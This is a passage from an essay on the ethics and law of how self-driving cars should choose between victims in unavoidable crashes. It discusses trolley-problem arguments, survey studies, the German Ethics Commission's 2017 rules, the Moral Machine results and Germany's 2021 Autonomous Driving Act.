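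The second charge, which he takes from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, is that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. For each act, the car multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the act with the highest total. Trolley cases help to fix the values, and engineers have to estimate the probabilities. In the example above, trolley cases might show that killing the person on the pavement is worse than failing to save someone in the lane. If programmers gave that death twice the weight of the others, braking would be the better choice even in the second row, with an expected harm of 0.75 against 1.2 for swerving.

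Keeling rejects the remaining charges, which are that engineers cannot build answers from trolley cases into systems that learn from examples, and that the choice of values is a political matter for everyone affected. There is reason to agree with him up to a point, since someone has to judge whether a trained system behaves well, and people who negotiate a political compromise need views of their own to bring to it. But his defence shows only that trolley cases are relevant, not that they yield a rule for cars. The car's calculation could include Zoglauer's distinction between a side effect and a means as a value, but most of the calculation would remain to be done.

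Hölzer is more doubtful that such distinctions can support a policy at all. Paulo and Kirchmair accept the usual verdicts on the switch and the bridge, though they admit that no explanation of them has convinced many philosophers. Hölzer points out that Judith Jarvis Thomson herself gave up the verdict on the switch more than thirty years after first defending it. If regulators did the same, swerving into someone would no longer be an option. Thomson's reversal also challenges Zoglauer's claim that any reasonable person would divert the tram. The challenge is weaker for cars, however, because in 2008 she changed her mind only about the bystander and still thought the driver should turn. How much weaker depends largely on whether a manufacturer, which put the car on the road, resembles the driver.

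Hölzer's engineering objections do not depend on that question. Paulo and Kirchmair assume cars that can drive anywhere without human help, but engineers approve automated driving only for specified roads, speeds and weather. Hölzer uses the term "ODD fallacy", from "operational design domain", for the mistake of inferring that a car that performs well in one setting will cope in all of them. He concludes that cars should brake by default in a crash rather than take evasive action. The invented figures support him where swerving is risky and estimates are poor, but not where the pavement is clearly empty. If cars braked by default, most would never face the choice at the switch in Zoglauer's analogy.

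### Risk in ordinary traffic

Even a car that can brake must sometimes decide who bears more of the danger. When it passes between a cyclist and a lorry, it has to choose how much room to leave each of them, even if nobody is about to crash. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call this a continuous trolley problem. They showed people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move the car sideways in 99 small steps. Moving it closer to one road user made a collision with that one more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The overall risk was lowest exactly in the middle.

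Participants nevertheless tended to move the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, and they moved it further when the numbers were more uneven. The effect was modest, at roughly two steps for each one-unit increase in the ratio of passengers. It was about as large when participants imagined sitting in the self-driving car themselves, even though they were then accepting a higher risk of death to protect others. Of the 4,104 people who began the survey, only the 1,807 who answered both control questions correctly were included in the results, and they were moving a picture, with no real risk to themselves.

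The participants were counting lives, but in a way that is easier to accept than diverting a tram, because nobody on the road is certain to die and everyone who drives imposes some risk on others. If the non-harm principle forbade every such risk, it would forbid driving. Zoglauer's examples are about choosing who dies, so they offer little help in deciding how much extra risk a cyclist should bear for the sake of five people in a car.

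The people who build these vehicles also disagree. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, 24 from Switzerland and 22 from elsewhere. Thirty-three had worked directly on self-driving vehicles, ten on artificial intelligence, automation or traffic control more generally, and three for regulators. The interviewers presented two stories. In one, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of a car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve and kill a pedestrian on the pavement. The interviewers then altered details, such as by adding people or making one of them pregnant, to see whether the experts would change their minds.

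Eight experts changed their opinion in both stories, six only in the first, two only in the second, and thirteen in neither. Eleven wavered without settling on a new view, and the other six avoided the question. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives, and ten put obeying the traffic rules above everything else. A few favoured protecting the car's occupants. Milford and colleagues describe the experts as broadly utilitarian, but strongly concerned about the effects on the community, the rules of the road, who was responsible for the danger, and who had accepted a risk. Since the researchers chose participants deliberately and found others through referrals, the proportions may not hold for the whole industry.

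Two of the answers bear on Zoglauer's analogy. One expert would steer towards a single person partly because a group's movements are harder to predict, a reason that doesn't apply to people on a tram track. Another refused to decide by the number of people at risk and compared the crash to taking a healthy person's organs to save ten patients. That expert treated the swerve like the push from the bridge, whereas Zoglauer's case for diverting the tram depends on distinguishing a diversion from a push.

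## The German Ethics Commission's rules on choosing victims

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission in 2016, and its fourteen members first met that September. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The other members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate, a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research. A working group led by the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf dealt with unavoidable harm. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules, of which rules 7, 8 and 9 concern what a car should do when it cannot avoid hurting someone or damaging something. Rule 5 takes priority over these and requires manufacturers to use every available means, from better brakes to limits on where the car may drive, to prevent such situations.

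### Human life first, and no standard for true dilemmas

Rule 7 places human life above everything else the law protects. If a car can prevent injury to a person by hitting an animal or damaging property, its makers must program it to do so, as far as the technology allows. The commission's members knew this was too simple, because a damaged road tanker could cause an oil spill, and a crash could bring down a large city's power grid, which might injure people. They adopted the rule anyway because engineers can implement it now and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

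Under Rule 8, the commission held that nobody can set a clear standard for choosing between one human life and another, or program an answer that is beyond ethical doubt, because such choices depend too much on the particular situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, which is roughly what Welzel concluded about the railway official at the switch. A court decides this afterwards with all the circumstances before it, while programmers would have to turn such a judgment into a general instruction beforehand. The commission wanted an independent public agency to collect the lessons of real accidents.

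The Commission's report also contains an objection based on self-determination. A driver on a hillside road comes upon several children playing, and must either drive over the cliff or risk killing them. A human driver decides for himself whether to accept his own death. In an automated car, a programmer has made that decision for him, which is objectionable even if the decision is right. This is a good reason to worry about the occupant, but it hardly applies to the children, who have no say in a human driver's decision either.

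Rule 8 alone would leave the accident algorithm without instructions in a situation where the car must still do something. Rule 9 provides some of those instructions.

### Four sentences that are hard to combine

Rule 9 strictly forbids distinguishing between potential victims by personal features (age, sex, and physical or mental condition). It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. The German original, the Ethik-Kommission's *Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), uses the word *Aufrechnung* for this offsetting, which lawyers also use for setting one debt against another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The rule also says that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not.

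Rogetzer thinks the permission contradicts nearly all of the bans. A car must compare the numbers of victims to choose the smaller one, and he understands offsetting to mean such a comparison. In his view, a commission of mostly duty-based thinkers allowed for reducing injuries without explaining how a car could act on that permission.

One way to resolve the conflict is to read the permission narrowly. According to a summary in a Bundestag paper from the same legislative term, programming to reduce injuries could be justifiable only if it respects the other bans. Much safety software easily meets that condition. For example, a car that slows down earlier near a school injures fewer people and sacrifices nobody. But the commission must have meant more than this, because its explanation of rule 9 includes programming for the lowest possible number of people injured or killed. The explanation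 also gives an elaborate defence of such programming that mentions "those sacrificed", which would be unnecessary for measures like earlier braking.

How much the commission's rules allow depends on who counts as uninvolved. Rogetzer reports two definitions from a 2018 article by Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White. On the first, a person is uninvolved if the car would leave her unharmed by not swerving. This forbids almost every choice to harm one person in order to spare others. The car could still steer to hit one member of a group of three instead of all three, but it could never turn towards anyone it would otherwise have missed. On the second definition, a person is uninvolved if she has not exposed herself to danger, so someone on the pavement is uninvolved and someone crossing the road is not. The car might then turn from three people on a crossing towards a fourth who is also on it. Rogetzer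 finds the second definition hard to program where it depends on whether a person feels safe. On either definition, a car with three pedestrians in its lane may not swerve onto the pavement and kill the person walking there.

The commission's members agreed that it is always wrong for an automated vehicle to kill someone, and that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several others. But they added that a different decision might be needed when several lives are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many innocent people as possible. In such a case, it "would appear reasonable" to choose the course in which the fewest people die. This is close to the idea of a community of danger. The commission had not finished discussing the question, reported that it had not reached a consensus in every respect, and recommended further study.

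### The argument from unknown victims

The commission accepted the judgment on the Aviation Security Act as binding on lawmakers, while noting that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute it. It therefore had to explain why a car might be programmed to reduce the number of deaths when the air force may not shoot down an airliner for the same purpose. The business ethicist Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, wrote in an article about the rules later in 2017 that the passengers in a hijacked aircraft are particular people whom the state decides to kill, whereas nobody yet knows whom a car will hit when programmers write its software.

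The argument is that a program that minimises casualties lowers the risk to every road user. They all therefore have reason to want it, even those it will kill, since they cannot know this beforehand. A rule that was in a person's own interest does not treat that person as a mere object, so it does not violate human dignity. The Ethics Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify in advance, but which everyone had reason to accept because it lowers the overall risk.

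The commission added the condition that the program must reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Suppose cars face only dilemmas with three people in the lane and one on the pavement, and everyone they hit dies. Let *a* be a person's yearly chance of being among the three and *b* the chance of being the one. If cars brake in their lane, the person's risk is *a*, and if they swerve, it is *b*. On average, *a* is three times as large as *b*, so swerving lowers the average risk. But for someone with *a* at one in a million and *b* at two in a million, such as the widower on his morning walk, swerving doubles the risk of death. Meeting the condition as worded would require the reduction *a* − *b* to be the same for everybody, and people's habits differ too much for that.

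Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had already examined this condition in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, which the commission cites, and Nida-Rümelin spoke about dilemmas at its expert hearing in January 2017. In a passage that Rogetzer quotes, they conclude that duty-based ethics does not automatically rule out minimising injuries, because the victims are undetermined at the time of the decision. But they see practical difficulties, one of which is that some groups are more fragile than others. Rogetzer cites figures by the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans for head-on crashes between identical cars, in which a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. If the same ratio held for pedestrians, hitting one 70-year-old would cause more deaths on average than hitting two 20-year-olds. Software that minimised deaths would then have to estimate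 ages and steer towards the young, which the ban on personal features forbids, while software that only counted people would comply with the ban but sometimes cause more deaths.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also worry about incentives and fairness. If cars protect whoever would be hurt most, a motorcyclist without a helmet is less likely to be hit than one wearing a helmet. Traffic offenders might likewise be protected at the expense of people who follow the rules. They think programmers could deal with these problems, but perhaps only by making so many exceptions that minimising injuries would no longer be the main aim.

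A deeper problem is that the man on the pavement is no longer an unknown victim once the car's sensors have detected him. His name doesn't have to be known for this, just as a defence minister need not know the passengers' names. The comparison with vaccination also fails here. A doctor who vaccinates a child does not know whether that child will be one of the few harmed, whereas the car's software has predicted the collision with this man before it turns the wheel.

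The court's ruling on hijacked airliners counts against the defence that nobody decides anything at the moment of the crash because the programmers made the decision earlier, when the victims were unknown. The German parliament was in the same position in January 2005, when it passed a general rule about airliners that nobody had yet hijacked. It could also have argued that the rule lowered everyone's risk of dying in an attack, but the court struck the rule down. Replacing the minister with an automatic missile battery programmed years in advance would not have helped, because if the passengers' dignity forbids shooting down the plane, it also forbids programming a machine to do so.

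The argument gives people a reason to prefer a general rule that lowers the risk for each of them. It works well for rules on speed limits, following distances and braking, which don't target particular people. It does not explain why the man on the pavement should have a weaker claim than an airline passenger. The commission seems to have recognized this, since it refused to conclude from its own argument that lives may be offset.

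Because of that refusal, a death can be a wrong even if it results from a manufacturer's permissible programming. The commission compares such a death to one caused by an airbag that inflates improperly, for which the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected. But the airbag has malfunctioned, whereas a car that swerves to reduce the number of victims is doing what its manufacturer intended.

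### Where Zoglauer stands

The rules came out on 20 June 2017, which left Zoglauer time to add a remark to the proofs of his book of that year but hardly enough to rework a chapter. No heading in the book names the commission, and he is not known to have commented on its rules anywhere else. The book's four pages on cars address the question that the rules answer, but any agreement with the rules has to be inferred from what he says about other cases.

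Rogetzer quotes a sentence from the shipwreck chapter in which Zoglauer holds that there can be a right to sacrifice oneself but no duty to do so. The commission clearly agrees that no one has a duty to give up their life for others, even if this is the only way to save them. Applying this to cars, it says that occupants' safety does not automatically rank below that of innocent people outside, but that occupants may not sacrifice the uninvolved.

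Zoglauer's verdict on the tram is more permissive than rule 9 about reducing the number of victims. If he held the same view about cars, he would have to allow the swerve onto the pavement, which the commission forbids. He might still consider the swerve unlawful, since a person can think an act morally right while accepting that the law prohibits it. Rogetzer, who refers readers to Zoglauer's tram chapter on this point, expects that the Constitutional Court would reject diverting the tram for the same reasons it rejected shooting down the airliner.

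There is less evidence of Zoglauer's view on the ban on personal features. He may well have agreed with it, but no statement of his shows this. A heading in the 2017 book asks "Darf man Leben werten?" (May one put a value on lives?), but it is in the chapter on assisted dying, where the usual question is whether life is still worth living for the patient herself. Someone could let patients make that judgement about their own lives and still forbid a car to rank strangers. Zoglauer also requires a judgement to hold for all similar cases, but "spare the younger person" passes that test because it is a general rule.

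### What the public would choose

Millions of people have ranked strangers in the way the commission forbids on the Moral Machine, a website that MIT researchers opened in 2016. It showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them to choose whether it should stay on course or swerve, given who would be harmed in each case. Each session had thirteen scenes. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in October 2018, with nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

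The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared the younger characters about three times out of four. The preference for humans agrees with rule 7, but Awad and colleagues pointed out that the preference for the young conflicts with rule 9. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries than in Latin America.

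These numbers are impressive, but they are weaker evidence for policy than they seem. The website's visitors were self-selected, and most of those who gave their details were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. They also had to choose one side or the other. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the option of treating both sides equally, most took it, whether the sides differed in age or in sex. People who would save a child if forced to choose do not necessarily want cars to be programmed to favor children.

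In *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, a collection of expert reactions from the Science Media Center, one expert welcomed the debate but raised a more basic objection. The expert doubted that a new technology requires new principles, because human rights treaties ratified by more than 160 states already protect the right to life and forbid discrimination. Such rights are meant to hold even against majorities, so survey results cannot refute them. *Die Regulierung von Dilemma Situationen beim autonomen Fahren* (2019), an article by lawyers, similarly tests possible criteria for choosing victims against the fundamental rights in the German constitution, above all human dignity.

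There is nevertheless a serious argument for considering age. Everyone's age changes over their life, while sex and skin colour hardly ever do. A rule that always spared the younger person would protect people when they are young, put them at greater risk when they are old, and probably lengthen the average life. Since nobody knows in advance at what age they might be in a car's path, the argument from unknown victims also supports distinguishing by age, the distinction the commission prohibits most strictly. The commission could answer that the rule does not lower everyone's risk equally, because people who are already seventy would face the greater risk without ever having had the earlier protection, but choosing by the number of victims does not lower everyone's risk equally either.

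### The law of 2021

Parliament wrote part of the commission's rules into law in the Autonomous Driving Act, which amended the Road Traffic Act and took effect on 28 July 2021. It allows driverless vehicles in approved operating areas if a person who can switch them off remotely supervises them. Section 1e requires every such vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system must choose between different protected interests, human life has the highest priority, as in rule 7. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal features, as in the first sentence of rule 9.

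The Road Traffic Act does not mention offsetting victims against one another, reducing their number or sparing the uninvolved. Section 1e therefore does not explicitly protect a bystander on the pavement, as long as the car ignores his age. A manufacturer could argue that a system designed to "reduce harm" should hit one person instead of three. A prosecutor could reply that the constitution and the criminal law still forbid killing an uninvolved person.

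Lando Kirchmair criticizes this gap in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, arguing that the Act leaves the real moral dilemmas largely unregulated. He thinks legislators should settle them, and in an earlier German article he argued from the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights that rules are needed across Europe. The case for this is strong, because without legal rules each company decides for itself, and the public may learn what it decided only after someone dies. Rule 8 supports the opposite view. The commission's members could not agree on when the number of victims should matter, so they had some reason to prefer an open question to a bad statute, and parliament may have felt the same.

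Later rules have extended the part that was easy to agree on. A German ordinance of 2022 set out the technical requirements and approval procedure. A 2022 European Union regulation on approving fully automated vehicles also bans weighing people by personal characteristics.
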